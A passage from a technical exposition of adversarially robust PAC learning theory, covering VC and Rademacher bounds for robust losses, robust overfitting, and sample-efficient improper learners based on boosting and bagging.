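That figure is much too high for linear classifiers. On inputs with $n$ coordinates, the class of classifiers that label $x$ by the sign of $a\cdot x-b$ has VC dimension $n+1$. Cullina and colleagues proved that the robust loss class also has VC dimension $n+1$ when the perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius in any of the usual norms. In the image example, the dimension is therefore 3,073, even if the adversary can shift the values by fractions of a step.

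In the case of thresholds on a line, the adversary's best move was the same against every hypothesis. With more coordinates it depends on the direction $a$, so one cannot simply shift the data and apply the ordinary theory. The proof uses distances instead. Against a positive example, the adversary does best by moving $x$ as far as possible in the direction that lowers the score $a\cdot x-b$. In a ball of radius $r$ this lowers the score by $r\|a\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|a\|_*$ is the largest value of $a\cdot v$ over vectors $v$ of norm at most 1. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the same positive number leaves the classifier unchanged, so we can scale them to make $\|a\|_*=1$. The classifier is then correct on the whole ball around $x_i$ exactly when

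$$z_i=y_i(a\cdot x_i-b)>r .$$

$z_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the decision boundary, with a minus sign if $x_i$ is on the wrong side. Without an adversary, the answer is correct when $z_i>0$. The adversary only raises the cut-off from 0 to $r$.

Moving the cut-off doesn't let the class shatter more points. For a fixed sample, the vector $(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ is a linear function of the $n+1$ numbers in $a$ and $b$, so all such vectors lie in a subspace of dimension at most $n+1$. If $m\ge n+2$, some nonzero vector $w$ is perpendicular to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that $\sum_i w_i\ge0$. Suppose now that some classifier were robustly correct at the examples with $w_i>0$ and wrong at all the others. Then $w_i(z_i-r)\ge0$ for every $i$, with strict inequality wherever $w_i>0$, so the sum of these terms would be positive. But $w$ is perpendicular to $(z_1,\dots,z_m)$, and therefore

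$$\sum_i w_i(z_i-r)=-r\sum_i w_i\le0 .$$

This is a contradiction, so no classifier produces that pattern, and the robust loss class cannot shatter $n+2$ examples.

The same argument works if the radius $r_i$ varies from point to point, as long as we choose the sign of $w$ to make $\sum_i w_ir_i\ge0$. It fails if the shape of the perturbation set varies, because the cut-off then depends on $a$ differently at each example. The perturbation sets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use to defeat bounded linear classifiers vary in shape.

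An adversary can even make the dimension smaller. Cullina and colleagues allow perturbation sets that are unbounded in some directions. If the adversary can set one coordinate to any value, any classifier that gives weight to that coordinate is wrong everywhere, and the robust loss class has dimension $n$ instead of $n+1$. The learner needs fewer examples because the hypotheses it competes with have become worse, but its final robust risk may still be high.

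With $D$ for the VC dimension of the robust loss class, their sample bound for RERM in the agnostic setting is

$$m\;\le\;C\,\frac{D\log(D/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for a universal constant $C$. For linear classifiers and norm balls, $D=n+1$. Up to logarithms, this is the ordinary rate of $n/\varepsilon^2$.

These bounds cover the worst distribution for each problem, so robust learning can still need much more data than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. Cullina and colleagues and *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) both cite an example by Schmidt and others, in which the learner must separate two spherical Gaussian clouds in $n$ dimensions. Ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples, while robust learning against changes of bounded size in each coordinate needs on the order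 of $\sqrt n$, whatever kind of classifier the learner uses. Both numbers are below the worst-case bound of order $n$, so the example is consistent with the theorem on linear classifiers, but it shows that robust learning can be harder than ordinary learning on easy data even when the VC dimensions are equal.

### Scores and margins

VC dimension is also a poor guide when the classifier produces a score and the label is only its sign. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel can generalise even though its class has infinite VC dimension, because generalisation depends on how far the scores are from zero. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives this as a reason to study the Rademacher complexity of robust losses. A practical reason is that adversarial training minimises a smoother loss of the score, since the 0–1 robust loss is computationally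 hard to minimise directly.

For a linear score $w\cdot x$, suppose the adversary may change each coordinate by at most $r$. This is an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and its dual norm is $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. The lowest value to which the adversary can push the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is

$$y\,w\cdot x-r\|w\|_1 .$$

A margin loss is 1 if the margin is at most zero, 0 if it is at least some $\theta>0$, and falls in a straight line in between. Write $\varphi_\theta$ for this function. Its steepest slope is $1/\theta$, and a standard lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses by $1/\theta$ times that of the margins. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every permitted $w$ then satisfies

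$$R_{\mathcal U}(w)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\varphi_\theta\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-r\|w\|_1\big)+\frac2\theta\,\hat{\mathfrak R}^{\mathrm{adv}}_m+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} ,$$

where $\hat{\mathfrak R}^{\mathrm{adv}}_m$ is the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case margins. The training term is stricter than robust training error, since it also penalises examples that the classifier gets right under every perturbation but by less than $\theta$. So this is a bound on the robust risk of whatever classifier training returns. It does not imply that the classifier comes close to the lowest robust risk in the class.

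What remains is to bound the complexity. Yin and colleagues do this for weight vectors with $\|w\|_p\le W$, where $p=1$ limits the sum of the absolute weights, $p=2$ limits the Euclidean length, and $p=\infty$ limits the largest weight. They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constants. With $\hat{\mathfrak R}_m$ for the complexity without an adversary, one version is

$$\max\Big\{\hat{\mathfrak R}_m,\;\frac{rW n^{1-1/p}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\Big\}\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}^{\mathrm{adv}}_m\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}_m+\frac{rW n^{1-1/p}}{2\sqrt m} .$$

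The upper bound follows from the form of the worst-case margin. Its first part, $y\,w\cdot x$, contributes the ordinary complexity. The penalty $r\|w\|_1$ is the same at every example, so its correlation with the random signs depends only on their sum, whose size is typically about $\sqrt m$. Dividing by $m$ gives $r\|w\|_1/\sqrt m$, up to the factor $1/2$. The input dimension enters because the largest possible $\|w\|_1$ is $Wn^{1-1/p}$, which occurs when the weight is spread evenly over all coordinates. The lower bound uses the fact that $w$ and $-w$ are both in the class and have the same penalty, so the two parts cannot cancel.

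With $n=3{,}072$ and pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the usual budget of 8 steps out of 255 is $r\approx0.031$. The factor $r\,n^{1-1/p}$ then depends heavily on how one limits the weights:

| Limit on the weights | Growth with input dimension | $r\,n^{1-1/p}$ for $n=3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lVert w\rVert_1\le W$ | none | 0.031 |
| $\lVert w\rVert_2\le W$ | $\sqrt n$ | 1.74 |
| $\lVert w\rVert_\infty\le W$ | $n$ | 96.4 |

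The extra term is therefore free of the dimension only for $p=1$. For other attacks the condition changes. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* extends the analysis to perturbations measured in any $\ell_s$ norm and gives a sharp characterisation of when a dimension term appears. One can find the factor from the same calculation, by asking how large the dual norm of $w$ can be when $\|w\|_p\le W$. It is

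$$n^{\max(0,\;1-1/s-1/p)} ,$$

so the dimension drops out exactly when $1/s+1/p\ge1$. Euclidean attacks on classifiers with bounded Euclidean weights ($s=p=2$) meet this condition. An $\ell_\infty$ attack on the same classifiers does not.

The extra term can remain small relative to the ordinary one even as the dimension grows. If the typical pixel value is around 0.5, an image with 3,072 values has Euclidean length of about 28, and for $p=2$ the standard bound on the ordinary complexity is about $28W/\sqrt m$. The adversary adds at most $0.87W/\sqrt m$, or roughly 3%. Both terms grow like $\sqrt n$. For linear classifiers on images, robustness therefore probably has its main effect on the training term, where an evenly spread $w$ of length $W$ needs an additional margin of $1.74W$ on every example.

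With 50,000 training images and the same pixel values, the complexity term is about $0.26\,W/\theta$. The bound gives no information unless $\theta/W$ is more than about 0.26, because otherwise this term exceeds 1. To bring the term down to 0.05, the classifier must keep most images at a Euclidean distance of at least 5 from its boundary, even after the attack, which is a large distance for images of length 28.

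### Neural networks

For ordinary neural networks, the best-known Rademacher bounds depend on the norms of the weight matrices and of the data, but not separately on the input dimension. Yin and colleagues prove that no such bound can hold under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because the complexity of the worst-case margins has a lower bound that grows explicitly with the dimension.

Yin and colleagues' positive result covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Finding the worst perturbation for such a network exactly is hard, so they replace the worst-case loss with an upper bound from a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. If the $\ell_1$ norm of the first layer's weights is bounded, the resulting margin bound does not depend explicitly on the dimension. Khim and Loh, in independent work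 at the same time, used a different upper bound on the loss. In Yin and colleagues' experiments on linear classifiers and networks, $\ell_1$ regularisation could reduce the robust generalisation error, and the gap between robust training and test error grew with the input dimension.

These experiments fit the bounds. However, the lower bound for networks is on Rademacher complexity, which controls the largest generalisation gap over the whole class, and a network that training finds may have a much smaller gap.

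Two other standard methods avoid taking the worst case over the class. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised classifier, which draws a hypothesis from a distribution $Q$ chosen after seeing the data. It compares $Q$ with a prior distribution $P$ fixed in advance. In one common form, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[R_{\mathcal U}(h)\big]\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[\text{robust training loss of }h\big]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}} ,$$

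where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far the learner has moved from the prior. Since the bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, it holds for the worst-case robust loss without any condition on the robust loss class.

This bound does not get around the impossibility theorem. The class $\mathcal H_m$ from the proof has one hypothesis for each way of failing on $m$ of $3m$ balls. With a uniform prior on this class, a learner that picks a single hypothesis has divergence $\ln\binom{3m}{m}\approx1.9m$, and the bound is about 0.98 for large $m$. If the learner instead draws at random from all the hypotheses with zero robust training loss, the divergence falls to about $0.39m$, but the bound is still about 0.44 however large $m$ is, while the true robust risk is about 0.27. No choice of prior can bring the bound down to zero on all the hard distributions,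 because a learner that draws its hypothesis from $Q$ is proper, so the theorem applies to it.

Stability arguments analyse the training algorithm. If replacing one training example changes the loss of the learned classifier by at most $\beta$ at every test point, then the expected gap between training and test loss is at most $\beta$. This also holds for the robust loss, but it is hard to prove that $\beta$ is small. The standard proof for gradient descent assumes that the loss is a smooth function of the weights, and taking the maximum over perturbations destroys smoothness. In the linear case, for example, the penalty $r\|w\|_1$ has a kink wherever a weight passes through zero. Near a kink, a small change in the data can reverse the direction of a gradient step.

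### Measured gaps

Robust test error can be much higher than robust training error. Yin and colleagues cite a residual network (a common deep architecture for images) trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The training used projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the image in small steps to increase the loss while staying within the allowed distance. The network's accuracy under attack was about 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images. This gap of 49 percentage points was much larger than the gap in ordinary accuracy. The figures are from 2018 and measure accuracy against one attack. A stronger attack could lower both accuracies.

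Montasser says the impossibility theorem mirrors this kind of overfitting, and Raman and colleagues also compare the two. The measurements agree with the theory in that low robust training error did not carry over to new data, but they don't show that the impossibility construction occurs in practice. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it would almost certainly miss the isolated errors that the construction with ordinary balls depends on. The errors it finds in trained networks must be easier to reach this way. The version of the construction for bounded linear classifiers needs perturbation sets unlike those in the experiment.

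Lack of data is at least as plausible an explanation. In the example of the two Gaussian clouds, robust learning needs more examples than standard learning does, whether the learner is proper or improper, so leaving the class would not help. Training several networks on different random subsets of the data and taking a majority vote might distinguish the explanations. In the impossibility construction, hypotheses trained on different samples fail at different points, and the vote corrects their errors. Networks that are short of data may well fail at the same perturbations, in which case voting would change little. But even a clear improvement would not prove that proper learning was the problem, because voting often helps ordinary classifiers too.

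### Knowing where the data lie

Unlabelled examples are often much cheaper than labelled ones, and Raman and colleagues point to 2020 work by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner on using them to learn VC classes properly. Unlabelled examples might help because part of the robust loss doesn't depend on labels. Ashtiani and colleagues define a margin loss for this part (different from $\varphi_\theta$), which is 1 if $h$ assigns both labels within the perturbation set of $x$ and 0 if it assigns the same label throughout.

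Suppose that the learner knows the distribution of the inputs $x$ exactly but not their labels, that $x$ always belongs to $\mathcal U(x)$, and that some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ has zero robust risk. The learner can discard every hypothesis whose expected margin loss is above zero without using any labels. The hypothesis with zero robust risk remains. Each remaining hypothesis gives the same label to $x$ and all its perturbations, so its robust risk equals its ordinary risk. The remaining hypotheses form a subset of $\mathcal H$, so their VC dimension is at most $d$, and ordinary ERM over them needs only the usual number of labelled examples. This learner is proper, and it works for every VC class and all perturbation sets that contain the original point.

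In the three-ball problem, for instance, a learner that is told the data lie on $x_1$ and $x_2$ discards $h_1$ and $h_2$ and returns $h_3$, which is correct.

A finite supply of unlabelled data can restore proper learning only with a further assumption, such as a finite VC dimension for the class of margin losses, which would let the learner estimate all of these losses from a sample. In the hard distributions of Montasser and colleagues, every label is $+1$, so a labelled example gives no more information than an unlabelled one. For any fixed number of examples of both kinds, every proper learner still fails on a large enough block of balls.

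### When averages stay in the class

The hard classes are also far from convex. A class of real-valued functions is convex if every weighted average of its members is also a member. A class of $\pm1$-valued classifiers with more than one member is never convex, because where two members disagree, their average is neither $+1$ nor $-1$. Classes can be convex in regression, the setting of *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (2022).

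Averaging helps because the hypotheses in the hard classes err at different points. In the three-ball class, the average of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ is 1 at most points and $1/3$ at the three private points. Its largest error on a positive example is $2/3$, whereas each hypothesis alone has an error of 2 at its private point.

For one family of convex classes, a proper guarantee follows from Montasser's bound on RERM under perturbations fixed before the sample is drawn. Start with a class $\mathcal H$ of $\pm1$-valued classifiers with VC dimension $d$, and let $\mathcal F$ contain all weighted averages of finitely many members. Labels are still $\pm1$, the loss is the largest absolute error over $\mathcal U(x)$, and some member of $\mathcal H$ has zero robust risk. The learner draws $N$ separate samples of $n$ examples, runs RERM over $\mathcal H$ on each, and returns the average $\bar f$ of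 the results, which belongs to $\mathcal F$. At any perturbation $z$, the error of $\bar f$ is twice the share of the $N$ hypotheses that mislabel $z$. By Montasser's bound, the expected share is small even at the worst $z$. Uniform convergence with the roles of points and hypotheses swapped then keeps the actual shares close to their expected values at all $z$ together, once $N$ is large compared with the dual VC dimension $d^*$. The expected robust loss is therefore at most

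$$\tilde O\Big(\frac dn\Big)+O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{d^*}{N}}\Big) ,$$

and both terms go to zero as $n$ and $N$ grow.

This argument works even if no proper learner can robustly learn $\mathcal H$. The learner is proper only with respect to the larger class $\mathcal F$, and the function it returns, $\bar f$, outputs a score rather than a label. The sign of $\bar f$ is a majority vote over members of $\mathcal H$, and this vote usually lies outside $\mathcal H$.

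## How much data does a learner need if it may leave the class?

A learner that may leave the class needs only as much data as ordinary PAC learning, up to constants, but nobody proved this until August 2026. The first learner to succeed on every VC class dates from 2019, and its sample bound could be exponential in $d$.

### Why a vote can be robust

A majority vote over $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ solves the three-ball problem because no two of them err at the same point. For the same reason, the majority vote of any three different members of $\mathcal H_m$ is correct on all $3m$ balls.

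These votes need no data because the hypotheses agree almost everywhere on the correct answer. In most classes, the hypotheses must be fitted to data before the vote. For example, a majority vote over three arbitrary thresholds is the middle threshold, which may be far from the right one. The learners below therefore run RERM on different parts of the training sample. In the realizable setting, each hypothesis is robustly correct on its own part, and the vote is correct at a perturbation if fewer than half of the hypotheses err there.

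### From an exponential bound to a conjecture

Montasser and colleagues published the first such learner in 2019, together with the impossibility theorem. Given $m$ examples in the realizable setting, it works as follows:

1. Run RERM on every set of $n$ training examples, where $n$ is of order $d$. This gives a finite list of candidate voters.
2. Replace each training example by all its perturbations. There may be infinitely many, but two perturbations are interchangeable if exactly the same candidates err at both, so keep one of each kind. Sauer's lemma, with the roles of points and hypotheses swapped, limits what remains to $(e^2m/d)^{dd^*}$ points.
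3. Apply boosting, which adds one voter at a time and gives more weight to the points that earlier voters got wrong. The number of rounds is of the order of the logarithm of the number of points. At the end, at least 5/9 of the voters are right at every perturbation of every training example.
4. Keep order $d^*$ of the voters, chosen so that the majority is still right at all these perturbations.

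Boosting works only if, for every weighting of the points, some candidate has weighted error below 1/3. Ordinary PAC theory guarantees that, for each weighting, there are $n$ perturbations such that every hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ that fits them has weighted error below 1/3. These perturbations come from at most $n$ training examples. RERM run on those examples returns a hypothesis that is correct on all their perturbations, including the chosen $n$, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

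Each voter depends on order $d$ training examples, so one could rebuild the whole vote from order $d\cdot d^*$ of them. This is sample compression. A classifier that one can rebuild from a few training examples, and that is also correct on the rest, generalises, because there are only so many ways to choose the few. The resulting bound is of order

$$\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

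For a class with $d=10$ and $d^*=2{,}047$, the product $d\cdot d^*$ is 20,470, where the ordinary bound has only $d=10$. Listing all the candidates also takes on the order of $m^d$ calls to RERM.

It was unclear whether robust learning needs that many examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, approached the question by characterising which pairs of class and perturbation sets are learnable. They use a graph in which each vertex is a data set of $n$ examples on which some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ has zero robust loss. An edge joins two data sets if they share $n-1$ examples and the two remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets.

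Let $z$ be a point in the overlap. A learner that trains on the $n-1$ shared examples and is then tested on $z$ receives the same input for both data sets, so any label it predicts is wrong for one of them. We record the prediction by pointing the edge towards the data set for which it is right. In each data set, the examples whose edges point away are then the ones the learner gets wrong after training on the other $n-1$.

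The dimension Montasser and colleagues defined in 2022 is the largest $n$ for which failure is unavoidable on some finite part of the graph: however one directs the edges, some data set has at least $n/3$ such examples. They proved that a class is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is the dimension divided by $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The same graph gives a nearly optimal learner for each pair of class and perturbation sets. With $2n-1$ examples, its worst expected robust risk is at most four times the best any learner achieves with $n$.

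The dimension is hard to compute, though. The 2022 upper bound on it was of the order of the smaller of $d\cdot d^*$ and the VC dimension of the robust loss class, up to logarithms. The first can be exponential in $d$, and the second can be infinite. The paper conjectured that the dimension is never more than order $d$.

### Bagging

Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026 by analysing a much simpler learner. It uses bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating"), which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996: train the same method on many random resamples of the data and let the results vote. For each voter, Montasser's learner picks a random number $t$ between $m/4$ and $m-1$, draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ examples in the sample, and runs RERM on them. It takes the majority vote of order $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ such runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust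 risk of the vote is at most of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The analysis builds on Montasser's bound for perturbations fixed before the sample is drawn, which limits how often RERMs trained on different samples err at the same perturbation. Montasser applies the bound to the training sample itself, treating the $m$ examples as the whole distribution. A resample of size $m-1$ misses any given example with probability at least $1/e$, and only RERMs whose resample missed the example can err at its perturbations. So the share of these RERMs that err at a given perturbation is at most $e$ times the share among all RERMs. On most examples this is still well below one half, so their majority vote is right.

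Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same realizable rate independently and posted their preprint in September. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. In its idealised form, it takes a majority vote of the predictors that RERM returns on all $2^m$ subsets of the sample.

Both preprints disclose that AI models helped substantially with the ideas. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came out of a long exchange with two models, and Montasser used models to help develop several ideas and proofs. Readers can check the central result themselves, because Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof of it is about a page long.

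### The counting proof

Take a sample of $m$ examples on which some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ has zero robust loss. For each subset $A$ of the sample, let $h_A$ be the output of RERM on $A$. For each example $(x_i,y_i)$, take the majority vote of the hypotheses $h_A$ over all subsets $A$ of the other $m-1$ examples, and check whether it is correct on all of $\mathcal U(x_i)$. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which this check fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that $q\le 60d$ for every $m$.

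The hard class $\mathcal H_m$ shows why the vote can be trusted even if RERM returns the same hypothesis repeatedly. Suppose the vote errs at a private point. Only one hypothesis $h$ errs there, so RERM must have returned $h$ on at least half of the subsets. None of these subsets contains a training example on which $h$ fails. If $h$ failed on $r$ training examples, only a $2^{-r}$ share of all subsets would avoid them, so $r$ is at most 1. Each of these subsets typically contains only half of the training examples. The left-out examples therefore serve as a test set for $h$, and $h$ is robustly correct on all but at most one of them.

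For a general class, many hypotheses may err at the same perturbation, so the proof counts subsets. For each of the $q$ failures, it fixes a witness $z_i$, a perturbation in $\mathcal U(x_i)$ at which the vote is wrong.

**Many subsets err at many witnesses.** At least half of the subsets that leave out example $i$ give a hypothesis that errs at $z_i$. Half of all subsets leave out $i$, so at least a quarter of all subsets err at $z_i$. On average over $A$, then, $h_A$ errs at $q/4$ or more of the witnesses. Let $p$ be the share of subsets for which $h_A$ errs at $q/5$ or more of them. No hypothesis errs at more than $q$ witnesses, so

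$$\frac q4\;\le\;p\,q+(1-p)\,\frac q5 ,$$

and therefore $p\ge1/16$.

**There are few error patterns.** The witnesses are $q$ fixed points, so Sauer's lemma applies to them. If $q>d$, members of $\mathcal H$ can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on them. At least $2^m/16$ subsets produce a pattern with $q/5$ or more errors. One such pattern must therefore come from at least

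$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

different subsets.

**If $h_A$ errs at $z_i$, then $A$ does not contain example $i$.** This is because $h_A$ is correct on all of $\mathcal U(x_i)$, including at $z_i$, whenever $A$ contains example $i$. So every subset that produces the chosen pattern leaves out the same $q/5$ or more examples, and there are at most $2^{m-q/5}$ such subsets.

Comparing the two counts gives

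$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d .$$

The left side is exponential in $q$ and the right side is only polynomial, so $q$ cannot be large. At $q=60d$ the left side is $4096^d$, while the right side is about $16\cdot163^d$, which is smaller. The gap widens for larger $q$, so $q\le60d$.

The argument uses only the witnesses, one point from each perturbation set, so the size and shape of the sets don't matter. If the learner used a single RERM hypothesis instead of a vote, the argument would fail at its first step. The adversary could still choose a witness against that hypothesis, but hypotheses trained on other subsets might all be right at that point. A failure of the vote, by contrast, means that half of the hypotheses err at the same point.

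The examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so training on $m-1$ of them and testing on the one left out is the same as testing on a fresh example. The expected robust risk after $m-1$ examples is therefore at most $60d/m$. For $d=1$, about 600 examples are enough to bring it down to 0.1.

There is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn. With 600 examples from block 600 of that class, every proper learner has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 for some choice of the hidden set, while binomial bagging has an expected robust risk of at most 0.1 for every choice.

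The constant 60 is loose. When $d=1$, Sauer's lemma allows only $q+1$ patterns, and $2^{q/5}\le16(q+1)$ fails for all $q\ge49$, so 480 examples suffice. This is still far more than the best guarantee for ordinary learning, where a classical algorithm has expected risk at most $d/m$ and so needs only 10 examples for $d=1$. "No more data, up to constants" can therefore still mean many more examples in practice, though the gap may come from the proof rather than the problem.

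A bound on the expected risk also gives little control over the risk on unlucky samples. To get a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Hanneke and Shaeiri run the vote on the first $t$ examples for every $t$ from about $m/4$ to $m-1$, then take a majority of these votes. If the final majority errs at some perturbation, at least half of the separate votes err there too, so the final majority's robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of the separate votes. This average is much less likely than a single vote's risk to be far above its expected value, which gives the rate $(d+\log(1/\delta))/m$.

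### When no hypothesis is perfect

In the agnostic setting, there may be no hypothesis that fits all the examples, so the one RERM returns can be wrong on an example it was trained on. The third step of the counting proof then fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the errors on the kept examples with the errors on the left-out examples.

Let $r$ be the smallest number of robust errors that any member of $\mathcal H$ makes on the sample. For each $i$, consider the RERMs trained without example $i$. Let $z_i$ be the perturbation of $x_i$ at which the largest share of them err, and let $p_i$ be that share. Now choose a subset $A$ at random:

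- Among the left-out examples, $h_A$ errs at $\frac12\sum_i p_i$ of the witnesses on average.
- Among the kept examples, it errs at no more than $r/2$ on average. The best hypothesis for the whole sample makes $r/2$ robust errors on the kept half, and RERM does at least as well there.

The difference between these two counts measures how well the errors of $h_A$ correlate with the random choice of $A$. This is the quantity that Rademacher complexity bounds, and for VC dimension $d$ it is at most of order $\sqrt{dm}$. Hence, for some constant $C$,

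$$\sum_{i=1}^m p_i\;\le\; r+C\sqrt{dm} .$$

Dividing by $m$ gives an excess over the best hypothesis of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, the same as in ordinary agnostic learning. But $p_i$ is a share of votes, and the learner has to output a label. A majority vote fails on every example with $p_i$ above 1/2, and there can be almost $2\sum_i p_i$ such examples. So the vote might have nearly twice the robust risk of the best hypothesis, which is too much for agnostic learning.

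Choosing a different cut-off $u$ solves this, so that the classifier answers $+1$ wherever at least a share $u$ of the hypotheses do. If $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the classifier fails on example $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. The expected number of failures is then $\sum_i p_i$, so some value of $u$ gives at most that many. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner uses the first two thirds of the data to average the vote shares over several sample sizes, then picks the best $u$ on the last third. Picking $u$ is again the problem of learning a threshold on a line, because only the lowest share in $\mathcal U(x)$ matters for a positive example and only the highest for a negative one.

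With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's output satisfies

$$R_{\mathcal U}(\hat h)\le R^*_{\mathcal U}+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*_{\mathcal U}\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

In the worst case, this requires on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples. No learner can do better in general, because ordinary learning already needs that many. If the best hypothesis has a low robust risk, far fewer examples are enough. With $R^*_{\mathcal U}=\varepsilon=0.01$, the factor multiplying $d+\log(1/\delta)$ is of order 100 instead of 10,000.

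Montasser's agnostic learner is slightly weaker. It relies on a reduction from the 2019 paper: call RERM once to find the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis fits robustly, discard the rest, and boost the realizable learner on that part. The excess risk is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log^2 m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}} ,$$

which is worse by a factor of about $\log m$.

### The price in RERM calls

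The dual VC dimension has disappeared from the sample size, but it still governs how many hypotheses the learner must train. An exact vote over all subsets is out of the question, so the learner draws some at random. As with the averages in convex classes, order $d^*$ of them are enough to keep the vote shares close to the exact ones at every point. At a fixed $\delta$, the costs grow as follows:

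| Learner | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | RERM calls, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting and compression (2019) | $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$, with log factors | $d\,d^*/\varepsilon^2$, with log factors | $m^d$ |
| Bootstrap bagging (August 2026) | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$, with log factors | $d^*$ |
| Binomial bagging, random subsets (September 2026) | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $m\,(d^*+\log m)$ |

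Binomial bagging needs more calls because it repeats the vote for many sample sizes. In both kinds of bagging, the runs are independent and can be done in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the previous one.

Montasser proved that fewer than $d^*$ voters are not always enough for robust learning. For every $d$ and every sample size, there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ on which a learner limited to $d^*-1$ calls has, for some realizable distribution, robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, Montasser notes that a majority vote of three independently trained ERMs achieves the optimal rate.

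For $d=3$, $d^*$ can be 15, so consider a learner that makes 14 calls to RERM. Each point where the adversary can act has a base label $b$ and a list $J$ of at most seven hypotheses. The hypotheses in $J$ label the point $-b$, and all others label it $b$. All perturbations of an example with label $y$ have base label $y$, so the learner would never err if it had access to the base labels. But it has access to the class only through the hypotheses that RERM returns.

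Suppose RERM has returned 14 different hypotheses. Split them into two groups of seven and look at two points:

| Point | Base label | List $J$ | First group answers | Second group answers | All other hypotheses answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | +1 | first group | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| $z'$ | −1 | second group | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each of the 14 hypotheses gives $z$ and $z'$ the same label, and the vote is tied seven to seven at both points, but the two points need opposite labels. Montasser makes the class so large that the one hypothesis with zero robust risk is almost certainly not among the 14. The points also come in many blocks with randomly shuffled names, so the learner can't tell from the training data which of the two points in a new block is $z$. Whatever the learner does with its 14 hypotheses, it errs on about half of the test examples.

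With 15 different hypotheses, the majority vote no longer ties. At most seven of them can be on any list, so at least eight give the base label, and the vote has zero robust risk.

The lower bound applies to learners that can access the class only through RERM. A learner that knows the class may find a robust classifier in other ways. For example, a single RERM is enough for linear classifiers with norm balls. If the benchmark is slightly stricter, a learner can also smooth the output of one RERM instead of training many.

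RERM may be hard to compute. Montasser's result shows that, in the realizable setting, an efficient algorithm for RERM gives an efficient robust learner that runs it order $d^*$ times. The agnostic setting also requires an efficient way to evaluate a hypothesis's robust loss. For neural networks, neither task is guaranteed to be efficient. If adversarial training replaces RERM, a network can err on an image it trained on, so an error at a witness no longer implies that the example was left out, and the counting proof does not apply. Bagging may still help in practice. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying it against robust overfitting, but neither preprint includes experiments.

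### Particular perturbation sets

The rate $d/\varepsilon$ is optimal only among bounds that hold for all perturbation sets. Such bounds must cover the case $\mathcal U(x)=\{x\}$, where the lower bounds for ordinary learning apply. For a particular $\mathcal U$, a learner may need far fewer examples, and even finite VC dimension is not always necessary.

Montasser and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2019. Let $\mathcal H$ contain every possible classifier on an infinite space, and let the adversary replace any point with any other. The VC dimension is infinite, but only the two constant classifiers can have robust risk below 1. In the realizable setting, the learner can identify the right one from a single example. The 2022 paper adds a more natural case. The inputs have infinitely many coordinates, the hypotheses are linear classifiers with boundaries through the origin, and the adversary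 can change every coordinate except the first 20. The learner can ignore the rest, so on the order of 20 examples are enough for a fixed accuracy.

Bagging may be the wrong method for classes of infinite VC dimension. Like adversarial training, it uses only the perturbation sets of the training examples. Montasser and colleagues call such learners local, and in 2022 they proved that local learners can fail on a problem that another learner solves without any data.

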